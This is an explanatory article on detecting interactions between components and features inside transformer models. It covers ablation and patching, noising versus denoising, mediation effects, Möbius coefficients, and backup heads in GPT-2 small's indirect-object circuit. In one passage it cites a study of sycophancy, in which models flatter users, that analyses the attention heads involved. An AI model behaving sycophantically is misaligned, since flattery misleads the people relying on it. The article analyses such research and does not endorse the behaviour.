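# Features That Matter Only in Combination: How Interactions Inside AI Models Are Detected and What Single-Feature Attribution Misses

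## What does it mean for features to matter only jointly?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by studying the network's internal parts. Much of its evidence comes from experiments in which a researcher removes or alters one part, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. Researchers can repeat this for every part and rank the parts by their effect. The ranking is trustworthy if the parts' separate contributions add up, but often they don't. For example, two parts can do the same job, so that removing either one changes nothing while removing both destroys the behaviour. The ranking would then put both parts at the bottom. An interaction is the joint effect of several parts minus the sum of their separate effects.

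### Components, features and circuits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a way that much interpretability work builds on. Each layer takes its input from a running vector at each token's position, called the residual stream, and adds its output back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers contain several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between token positions. MLP layers, which are small feed-forward networks, process each position separately. At the end, a final matrix converts the stream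 into logits, the raw scores from which the model computes a probability for each possible next token.

A component is any internal part of a model that a researcher can intervene on, such as a head or an MLP layer. Many researchers prefer to study finer units called features, because one head's output usually mixes several kinds of information. A feature is a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally for a given input) that tends to represent something recognisable. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) write a feature's contribution as its strength on the current input times its direction, so removing the feature means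 subtracting that product.

An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so an experiment that removes features has to keep the reconstruction error from affecting the result. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) does this by encoding the activation, setting the chosen features to zero, decoding, and then adding back what the SAE failed to capture. Zeroing nine features chosen for one task cut the model's accuracy on that task from 100% to 18.4%, while zeroing random sets of nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. This is good evidence that the nine features matter as a group, but it doesn't show whether zeroing any one of them alone would have lowered accuracy.

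A circuit is a set of components that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. The most studied example handles indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model. In this task, the model completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

Parts of a model that only add to a common sum can still interact because of how later layers process that sum. Ma and colleagues prove that features removed at a single point in the model have exactly additive effects if the rest of the model is affine over the activations in question, which roughly means that it responds in straight lines. Attention and MLP layers are nonlinear, so additivity is no longer guaranteed. Components in different layers can interact even without nonlinearity. If a later head takes its input from what an earlier head added, ablating the later head also removes whatever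 the earlier one was contributing through it.

### Ablation and patching

Ablating a component means removing its contribution by setting it to zero, to its average over a dataset, or to its value on some other input. Setting it to zero is crude. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in" makes the model represent many things at once (the text is English, it concerns a landmark, a location comes next), and an ablation will have an effect if the component matters for any of them.

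Activation patching uses two prompts to narrow the question. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one activation with its saved value. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. A component that only encodes that the text is English has the same value on both prompts, so patching it doesn't change the answer.

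Patching can go in two directions between a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a contrasting corrupted prompt. Noising puts a value from the corrupted run into the clean run to test what breaks the behaviour. Denoising puts a value from the clean run into the corrupted run to test what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda call the difference between the two underrated, and most of what follows depends on it.

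Measuring interactions also requires choosing an output metric. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, which in the IOI example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Because the residual stream is a sum and the logits are close to linear in it, a component that adds 1 to the difference tends to add 1 regardless of what other components do. But adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Two components that add perfectly in logits can therefore appear to interact when measured in probabilities.

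### Four runs and one number

Take two components, A and B, and write 1 for a component in its normal state and 0 for one that the experimenter has ablated or corrupted. Running the model in all four combinations gives four outputs, and the interaction is

$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0).$$

The formula can be read as a difference of differences. It takes the effect of switching A on while B is on and subtracts the effect of switching A on while B is off. The result is zero if B's state doesn't change A's effect. Four textbook cases show the range of possible results.

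| How A and B combine | f(0,0) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(1,1) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (A + B) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AND (needs both) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR (needs at least one) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| XOR (needs exactly one) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Nobody usually has all four numbers to hand, though. An ablation study starts from the intact model, f(1,1), and counts losses. A denoising study starts from the corrupted run, f(0,0), and counts gains. The same four cases then look like this:

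| | Loss from ablating either part alone | Loss from ablating both | Gain from restoring either part alone | Gain from restoring both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Look at the zeros in the AND and OR rows. In an OR, ablating either part costs nothing and ablating both costs everything, so under ablation the parts matter only jointly; restore either one in a corrupted run, however, and the behaviour comes back in full. In an AND it is the other way round. Each part looks essential under ablation, while restoring either part alone gains nothing. "Matters only jointly" is therefore a fact about a pair of components together with a direction of testing, and nobody can state it about the components alone. (XOR is stranger still. Ablating one part makes the output go up.)

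A lamp with two independent bulbs is lit if either bulb works, so it goes dark only if both fail. This is an example of De Morgan's law from elementary logic. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) proves the general version for model inputs, in which an OR interaction becomes an AND interaction when we swap which state counts as masked and which as present.

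If I is the interaction between two parts, the loss from ablating both equals the sum of their separate losses minus I, while the gain from restoring both equals the sum of their separate gains plus I. An interaction can also be measured without choosing a second component. The loss from noising A minus the gain from denoising A equals the interaction between A and whatever was clean in the first run and corrupted in the second. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use this difference to measure how strongly a single attention head interacts with the rest of the model.

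Logic gates are a usable approximation of how real components interact. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that AND structures appear where one head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures where a backup component can take over from another. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted connections in GPT-2 small on the IOI task into AND, OR and additive groups, according to whether noising, denoising or both had identified them. They then removed one or two connections running into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR connection did almost nothing, and removing two additive connections did clearly more damage than removing one. The categories do predict something about how a real model responds to removals, though the check isn't fully independent, since the sorting already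 relied on intervention results.

### Reading the sign

Interactions in ablation experiments are most clearly described by comparing the joint damage with the sum of the separate damages. Joint damage is superadditive if it exceeds that sum and subadditive if it falls short. Superadditive damage suggests that the parts back each other up, as in an OR, while subadditive damage suggests that they depend on each other, as in an AND or a chain where one head feeds another. Subadditive damage can also occur only because the parts' effects overlap, for instance when either ablation alone spoils the same later step, so that doing both adds little further damage.

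This reading assumes that both parts help. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe a head in GPT-2 small that pushes towards the wrong name on the IOI task, so ablating it improves the logit difference by 1.25. After they ablate an earlier head that it relies on, ablating the later head improves the logit difference by only 0.62. The joint damage is therefore superadditive even though neither head backs up the other, because the later head is harmful and depends on the earlier one.

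Many authors write "synergy" and "redundancy" instead, but their definitions can conflict because some authors add parts to a model and others remove them. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, add parts and measure how much the model's error falls. They call a pair synergistic if adding both parts reduces the error by more than the sum of their separate reductions, and redundant if it reduces the error by less. An AND is therefore synergistic and an OR redundant. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, starts from the intact model and defines synergy as the damage from ablating parts together minus the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. Negative values mean redundancy, so here an OR is synergistic and an AND redundant. In *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026),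 positive pair terms between attention heads indicate shared information, and therefore redundancy.

Confusion over labels leads to wrong conclusions. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a transformer for data on gene activity in single cells. He ablated eight triplets of SAE features, in every combination, and measured the effect on downstream features. Out of 5,000 measurements, 4,703 were subadditive, 290 additive and only 7 superadditive. Kendiukhov calls superadditive damage synergy and, finding almost none, concludes that the model contains no logic gates that need several of these features to be present at once. But such gates would produce heavily subadditive damage. In a three-way AND, ablating any one feature removes the whole output and ablating all three removes no more, so the joint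 damage is a third of the sum of the separate damages. The subadditive results don't prove that the model contains such gates, since overlapping effects would look the same. They are evidence against backup among the tested features, although "massive redundancy" would suggest to most readers that such backup is common.

A similar puzzle comes up in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which examines a transformer that classifies jets of particles from physics experiments. For one pair of heads, the separate ablations lower the logit difference by a total of 2.244, while ablating both together lowers it by only 0.732. The paper labels the pair strongly redundant and notes that the two heads closely resemble each other. But if each head were a spare for the other, ablating either one alone would do little damage and ablating both would do a lot. Here, at least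 one head must lower the logit difference by 1.122 or more when ablated alone, so ablating the other head as well restores part of the loss. Neither an OR nor a plain AND would produce this pattern, which looks more like two parts that have to stay in balance.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, gives another interpretation of the same sign. Ablating six heads together caused only 0.17 to 0.24 times the summed damage from ablating each one separately, which the paper explains by saying that the heads compensate for each other. That explanation can't be right as stated, because the heads can't compensate for each other when all of them are missing. Many papers make this kind of mistake, so it helps to translate every such claim back into the four runs.

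Ratios also need careful reading because they can be large even when the amounts being compared are small. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, the highest ratio of excess damage to expected damage, +0.678, comes from dividing 0.122 by 0.180. The study sensibly bases its one firm finding on the raw difference of −1.806 in another model.

### Groups of three or more

With more than two components, the table of four outputs becomes a list with one output for every subset of components that can be left active. Each subset is called a coalition, a term from game theory. The function v(S) gives the model's output when only the components in coalition S are active. Ma and colleagues build such a function from SAE features. For each prompt, they take the sixteen most active features at one layer, keep some, remove the others, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

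The counterpart of the interaction for a group T is its Möbius coefficient,

$$m(T) = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|A|}\, v(A),$$

where the sum runs over all subsets A of T, including the empty one and T itself, and the vertical bars stand for the number of members. For a pair it reduces to the formula with four terms. For three components it takes the output with all three active, subtracts the three pairs, adds back the three singles and subtracts the output with none. This is the inclusion-exclusion rule for counting overlapping sets, whose job is to avoid counting anything twice. *GRALIS* (2026) describes the coefficient as the part of a group's value that no smaller group inside it explains, and the number of members is the interaction's order. As *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) sets out, the process also runs in reverse: add up the coefficients of all groups inside S and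 the result is v(S) exactly, so no information goes missing.

The same arithmetic works on a model's inputs, where it is perhaps easier to picture. *Learning to Understand* (2024) applies it to the words of "Her acting never fails to impress". It gives the pair "never" and "fails" a coefficient for the double negative, in addition to one for each word.

In a made-up example with three components, A and B can each supply a signal that C needs. Either one is enough, and C also contributes a little by itself.

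| Active components | Output v | Möbius coefficient m |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| A, B | 0 | 0 |
| A, C | 3 | 2 |
| B, C | 3 | 2 |
| A, B, C | 3 | −2 |

The last coefficient, for the full group, is 3 − (0 + 3 + 3) + (0 + 0 + 1) − 0 = −2. It is negative because C gains 2 from either A's signal or B's, but no more from both together. The two pair coefficients count this gain twice, so the last coefficient subtracts 2. The coefficients add up to 1 + 2 + 2 − 2 = 3, the output of the intact model.

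Removing A or B alone leaves the output unchanged, while removing C lowers it by 3, so ranking features by removing them one at a time identifies only C. Removing A and B together lowers the output by 2. This effect is superadditive, meaning larger than the sum of the two separate effects, and it correctly shows that A and B are backups for each other. Yet the table gives the pair A, B a coefficient of 0, because the coefficient describes the pair with C switched off, when nothing uses their signal, and the ablation describes it with C switched on. *GRALIS* includes the identity that links the two. The interaction of a pair against a given background is the sum of the coefficients of the pair itself and of every group that combines the pair with members of that background. Here the sum is 0 + (−2) = −2, which becomes +2 in the ablation because the ablation measures the drop in output.

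The pair A, C is more worrying. C uses A, and their coefficient is 2. But removing A doesn't change the output, while removing C lowers it by 3 and removing both also lowers it by 3, so the excess is zero. B substitutes for A when A is removed, which hides the link between A and C. A researcher who ablated every pair in this small model would find that A and B back each other up but miss the links from each of them to C.

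Some papers, including *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), apply the formula to sets of ablated components instead of active ones. In the example above, the same eight outputs then give a pair term of +2 for A and B and 0 for A and C. A statement such as "the pairwise interactions are small" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the formula was applied to active or ablated components.

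Looking at pairs of features may not be enough. Aghilar and colleagues consider three random bits and a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If the missing bits are filled in at random, the model does no better with two correct bits than with none. All single-bit and pairwise effects are therefore zero, and the third-order term accounts for all of the model's performance.

Testing every combination is infeasible, even in a small model. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs. That is a manageable number of extra runs, but there are also 487,344 triples, over 17 million groups of four, and about 2 × 10^43 subsets in total. Even the sixteen features that Ma and colleagues pick for a prompt have 65,536 subsets, of which they sample 384. Models have far more features than heads. Kendiukhov took 17.7 hours to trace 4,065 features at one layer of Geneformer,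 one at a time and on only 20 cells. At the same rate, tracing the roughly 8.3 million pairs of those features would take about four years.

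## Why do exact one-at-a-time tests miss joint effects?

Many researchers save computing time by using gradients to estimate the effects of patching, but these estimates introduce errors. Patching each component in turn and measuring its effect directly would remove these errors but would still miss joint effects, because each test changes one component while everything else stays in one particular state. The result holds only for that state.

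### Overdetermination and preemption

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the counterfactual theory of causation behind ablation and patching. Under this theory, which the philosopher David Lewis developed in 1973, one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Ablation applies the same test to a network's components. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, calls this the but-for test. The test is rarely wrong when it identifies a cause, but it misses too many.

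Suppose Jane and Julie each give Bob a lethal dose of poison. This is an OR, because either dose is enough to kill him. Bob would still have died if only one of them had poisoned him, so by the but-for test neither of them killed him. If each gives him half a lethal dose, it is an AND, because both doses are needed, and the test correctly identifies both Jane and Julie.

Philosophers call the case of the two lethal doses overdetermination, in which several causes act at once and each is sufficient alone. In preemption, one cause produces the effect, but a backup would have produced it otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives Lewis's example of two assassins who aim at a dictator. One fires, and the other holds back on seeing her pull the trigger. If the first had not fired, the second would have, and the dictator would still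 have died.

Mueller argues that both overdetermination and preemption can occur in neural networks. In a case of overdetermination, two neurons may feed a third whose activation levels off, so that either one alone brings it close to its maximum and removing just one has little effect. Backup heads are examples of preemption.

Overdetermination and perfect preemption both produce the four outputs of an OR, so ablation alone can't tell them apart. Mueller writes that single ablations would find the active component in a case of preemption and miss only the backup, but this is true only if the backup is an imperfect substitute. Backups usually are imperfect, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which they made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, leaving about 30% for a single ablation to detect. The active component then looks less important than it is, and single ablations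 still miss the backup.

Preemption is still easier to uncover than overdetermination. A researcher can ablate the components already found and test the rest again, and any backups should then show an effect. With overdetermination, there may be no first component to start from, so Mueller thinks some search over sets of components may be necessary.

Lewis explained the assassin case by tracing a chain of events. The death depended on the bullet in mid-flight, because by then the second assassin had already held back, and the bullet depended on the first assassin's aim. The closest counterpart in a transformer is path patching, which limits a patch's direct effect to one chosen later component. If a researcher changes only what the output receives directly from a head, later heads still receive that head's original output, so no backup head compensates and the test detects the active head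 but not the backup.

Mueller also warns against assuming that dependence carries along a chain of causes. For example, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards them, and ducking saves their life, but they would also have lived if there had been no boulder. He argues that dependence should carry along a chain in a network mainly where all the information has to pass through one bottleneck, and he sees no reason to expect such bottlenecks at the level of heads or features.

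Mueller argues that these puzzles about all-or-nothing events also apply to networks, whose outputs vary continuously. Largely redundant components still have small separate effects, but researchers usually apply a cutoff when deciding which components belong to a circuit, and this can exclude them. He also argues that missing even a few components matters, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would make the omissions systematic. But he concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect often add up, so each remains detectable.

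*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines how models answer questions about pictures that contradict what the models have learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads changed many answers, but for 85.5% of those answers, ablating any one head alone was not enough. The single-head ablations still moved the logit margin between the competing answers by 0.2 to 1.7. Counting changed answers therefore misses most of the heads' effect, which can be detected by measuring margins. In PaliGemma 3B, only 35.3% of the changed answers required ablating more than one head, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

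### Natural and pure indirect effects

Overdetermination explains why a test can return zero. To measure how much a test misses when the result isn't zero, Vaidyanathan and colleagues draw on causal mediation analysis, which epidemiologists use to separate the part of a treatment's effect that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, from the part that doesn't. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied the method to study gender bias in language models, with the model's internal components as mediators.

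Write a for the clean prompt and a′ for the corrupted one. Y(a) and Y(a′) are the model's outputs on them, and M(a) and M(a′) are the values that a component M takes. Noising runs the model on a but gives the component its corrupted value, which produces Y(a, M(a′)). Denoising produces Y(a′, M(a)). The two tests measure

$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a').$$

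NIE stands for natural indirect effect and PIE for pure indirect effect. Both describe what happens when M alone goes from its corrupted to its clean value. The difference is that everything else is clean in the NIE and corrupted in the PIE. (The names vary. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls both effects natural, and distinguishes a total from a pure version.) Subtracting one from the other gives

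$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').$$

This is the interaction formula for two parts, M and its bypass, which is everything that reaches the residual stream without going through M. For an attention head, the bypass is the stream entering the layer plus the outputs of the other heads in that layer. For an MLP layer, it is the stream to which the MLP adds its output. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same expression for what epidemiologists call mediated interaction.

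The effect of the bypass alone is the pure direct effect, PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′). The total difference between the clean and corrupted outputs is PIE + PDE + INT. With M and its bypass as the two inputs to a logic gate, the numbers are:

| | NIE (noising) | PIE (denoising) | INT | PDE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 |

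A negative interaction means that M contributes less in the intact model than it would in a corrupted one. Suppose a later head can compensate for M. In the clean run, the bypass carries the information that the later head uses, so noising M changes the output little. In the corrupted run, the bypass lacks that information, so the later head can't compensate and restoring M's clean value has its full effect.

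*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives a medical counterpart to the AND, taken from Pearl and Mackenzie. A drug activates a protein, and the two then attack a disease together. Neither the drug nor the activated protein has any effect on the disease alone, so both pure effects are zero and the whole benefit comes from the interaction.

### How large can the interaction be?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive an exact expression for the interaction. Let Ψ(z) be the output metric as a function of z, the residual stream to which M writes. Let δ_M be the change in M's output from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and δ_B the corresponding change in its bypass. The stream is a sum, so its values in the four runs form the corners of a parallelogram: the corrupted state, that state plus δ_M, that state plus δ_B, and that state plus both.

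The NIE and the PIE are the changes in Ψ along the two opposite sides that run in the direction δ_M. They can differ only if the slope of Ψ in that direction changes as the bypass moves from corrupted to clean. The rate at which a slope changes is a second derivative, and integrating it over the parallelogram gives

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_{z}\|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|.$$

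Here H̄ is the Hessian of Ψ (its matrix of second derivatives) averaged over the parallelogram, and the maximum is taken over the same parallelogram. The interaction is at most the distance M moves, times the distance its bypass moves, times the largest curvature of the later computation in that region.

For example, suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 0, M and its bypass each add 1, and Ψ(z) = z². The four outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 4, so the interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. The formula gives the same result, since both distances are 1 and the second derivative of z² is 2 everywhere.

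The interaction is exactly zero if M or its bypass doesn't change between the prompts. It is also zero if the later computation is affine over the parallelogram, since an affine function has no curvature. Strong curvature doesn't guarantee an interaction, because the computation may curve in directions unrelated to δ_M and δ_B. The bound therefore limits how large the interaction can be but doesn't predict its size.

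The formula implies that researchers can partly control the interaction, because a corrupted prompt that closely resembles the clean one usually keeps both distances short. On the IOI task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that swapping tokens for similar ones made the interaction nearly vanish. But four heads known to belong to the circuit also dropped out of the top 26 in the noising ranking, including one that ranked second with less similar prompts. Those heads help detect that a name appears twice, so their outputs change little when a name still appears twice in the corrupted prompt. A small interaction can therefore mean that the prompts no longer test the mechanism.

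### The effect of a group

So far the interaction is between one component and everything around it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a theorem for groups. Let Y(C) be the output of the clean run after noising every component in the group C, so that Y(∅) is the output of the intact model. Then

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \text{NIE}(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} \text{xINT}(T),$$

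$$\text{xINT}(T) = -\sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, Y(R).$$

The damage from noising a group C is the sum of the separate damages plus one cross-interaction term, xINT, for every subset with two or more members. When the terms are written out in the proof, the output for every subset strictly between the empty set and C appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign, so only Y(∅) and Y(C) remain. The theorem therefore holds for any model, but only experiments can show whether the cross-interaction terms are large.

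For a pair, xINT is positive when the damage is superadditive, so its sign is the opposite of INT's. An OR between two components gives an xINT of +1, and an AND gives −1.

The three-component example from earlier shows how the terms add up. Suppose A, B and C sit side by side in one layer, and a later layer combines C with the signal from A or B. Removing A, B or C alone does damage of 0, 0 or 3, respectively, and the only nonzero pair term is 2, for A and B. The three-way term is −2, because losing the signal does no further damage once C is gone. The total is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, which is the model's whole output.

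A group of k components has 2^k − k − 1 cross-interaction terms, so the published IOI circuit, with 26 heads, has 67,108,837. A one-at-a-time ranking measures only the 26 individual effects and implicitly sets every interaction term to zero.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show what this can hide in a circuit that earlier researchers had described without ablating combinations. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small reads a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and has to continue with a number above 41. The earlier researchers described the first few MLP layers as working mostly as a chain, each using the output of those before it. A pure chain would give every pair of layers a negative cross-interaction, but only four of the six pairs among the first four MLP layers have one. Ablating MLP1 lowers the logit difference by 0.374 and ablating MLP2 lowers it by 0.517,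 while ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Ablating MLP2 and MLP3 together also lowers it by more than the sum of their separate effects. MLP2 evidently overlaps in function with both of its neighbours, but only partly, because ablating it alone still has a clear effect.

### How much noising and denoising disagree

If components did not interact, noising and denoising would rank them in the same order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore compute the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

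| Task and model | Rank correlation of NIE and PIE |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.996 |
| IOI, dissimilar prompts, GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

For subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "is" or "are" to match the subject, the two tests lead to nearly the same conclusions. For Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL, knowing the order from one test barely helps predict the order from the other. These figures can't establish that interactions grow with model size, because the tasks and prompts differ as well.

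The low correlations probably overstate the practical problem. Most heads have almost no effect on a given task, so their order is close to arbitrary. In the denoising ranking for IOI, the heads at ranks 63 and 129 differ by only about 0.012 in logit difference, so the order of nearly half of the 144 heads matters little. But the rankings also disagree near the top. The head with the largest pure effect, +2.575, has an interaction of −2.281, so its noising effect is only +0.294 and it ranks twelfth by that measure.

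### Compiled models and benchmarks

Researchers can check a method for finding circuits only if they already know the correct circuit, which they don't for ordinary language models. One solution is Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformer weights, so researchers know the circuit in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found almost no interaction in 99 of 129 programs compiled this way.

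When a benchmark uses models without interactions, a method that ignores interactions can do as well as one that handles them. A high score on those 99 programs is therefore no evidence that a method would find a backup in GPT-2. The other 30 would make a more demanding test, and reporting benchmark results for such programs separately would help.

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) notes that compiled models are also unusual because most of their weights and activations are zero and no features share directions. It therefore trains new transformers to imitate compiled ones. During training, the researchers patch a component of the program and the matching component of the new model, and penalise the new model if the two outputs differ. They also patch components of the new model that have no counterpart in the program, and penalise any change in the output.

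The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinary models, but the training discourages backup. If a spare component made up for a patched one, the output would no longer match the program's, and the model would be penalized. It makes sense, then, that Gupta and colleagues could separate circuit members from other components by the size of their individual effects. Redundancy should remain in these models only where the original program contains it. However, the 99 of 129 figure is for compiled models and may not be the same for the trained ones.

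These benchmarks remain in use. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add 30 model-task pairs to InterpBench but kept only 8, mainly because 21 of the trained transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) repeats the concern that results on synthetic models may not transfer to naturally trained ones, and mentions a newer benchmark, MIB, that uses both. In 2024, Mueller proposed building overdetermination and preemption into toy models, which would test cases that most compiled programs leave out.

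### Ranking by the pure effect

When noising mixes a component's own effect with an interaction, ranking by the pure effect (PIE) identifies components that noising (NIE) undervalues. Four IOI heads that resemble the main answer-writing heads rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE.

But ranking by PIE misses ANDs instead of ORs. Nine other heads in the IOI circuit detect that a name has occurred before and pass that information on. Noising places all nine in the top 26, while denoising places only one of them there, at rank 19. Their information is useful only in combination with other information about the prompt, which is missing from the rest of the model in a corrupted run.

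Mueller, following Heimersheim and Nanda, recommends using both tests and keeping a component if either one shows an effect. This is a sensible default that works for a plain OR and a plain AND, but it can fail when the two are combined. In the example with A, B and C, noising A changes nothing because B still supplies the signal, and denoising A changes nothing because C is still corrupted. The NIE and the PIE of A are therefore both zero, as is the interaction between A and its bypass. The same is true of B. Yet noising A and B together removes two thirds of the output.

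Patching a whole group as one unit would catch this pair if someone thought to test it. It would not remove interactions in general, because the group has its own bypass.

### Interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure the interaction and learn from it instead of trying to eliminate it. They take this position from Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who argued for it in medicine in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, which can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it causes cancer only while the reflux continues, and the whole effect is interaction. High doses of radiation, by contrast, damage the gonads permanently, and the damage causes infertility even after exposure ends, which is a pure indirect effect. Distinguishing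 the two cases lets a doctor judge whether removing the exposure will still help.

The same reading works for a component in a network. If its effect is mostly pure, copying its clean activation into a corrupted prompt should reproduce much of that effect. If its pure effect is near zero and its interaction is large and positive, copying the activation will do little, because the component depends on the rest of the prompt. Any claim about what that component does should then include the prompts on which it was tested. A large negative interaction suggests that the noising score understates the component's effect, possibly because something else can produce the same effect.

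Measuring the interaction also takes little compute. Each component needs one noising run and one denoising run, so the 144 heads of GPT-2 small need 288 patched runs per pair of prompts, plus two unpatched runs. The researcher needs a real corrupted prompt. If they instead replace an activation with its average over many prompts, the component takes a value that no input would produce, and the PIE and INT are undefined.

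One number per component doesn't show which other component is involved, or reliably show the kind of relationship. Three of the four answer-writing backups mentioned above have negative interactions, which would suggest that they stand in for the main heads, but ablating the main heads together changed these three backups' effects by at most 0.02. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could check this only because the IOI circuit divides into groups with distinct roles, which earlier researchers had established by ablating heads in combination. They warn that in a model whose functions are more spread out, the interactions would blend several relationships and be hard to interpret. They propose using the measure to narrow a search over combinations, and say that it can't replace that search.

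## What did ablating groups of heads reveal in a well-studied circuit?

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is one of the few circuits whose discoverers removed heads in groups as well as one at a time. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built prompts from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3% of these prompts, and the average difference was 3.56.

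### The circuit and its backups

Wang and colleagues describe a three-step procedure: find the names in the prompt, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. For the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the remaining name is "Mary". They attribute the procedure to 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they sort into seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role |
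|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads' record |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Bring the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
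| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy names to the output once the name movers are gone |

The researchers worked backwards from the output with path patching, a method their paper introduced. They found three heads whose direct effect strongly favoured the correct name, L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0 (L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero), and two whose direct effect strongly opposed it. To test whether the first three copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended entirely to one name. That name's logit was among the five highest in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

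Several heads in the circuit did similar jobs, so the researchers wondered whether they had missed any. They ablated all three name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over prompts that mention three different people. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching on the ablated model and found other heads writing the answer. They called the eight strongest of these heads "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two mostly copy the wrong name.

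Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was responsible, but they didn't test this. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, which could favor networks with backup parts.

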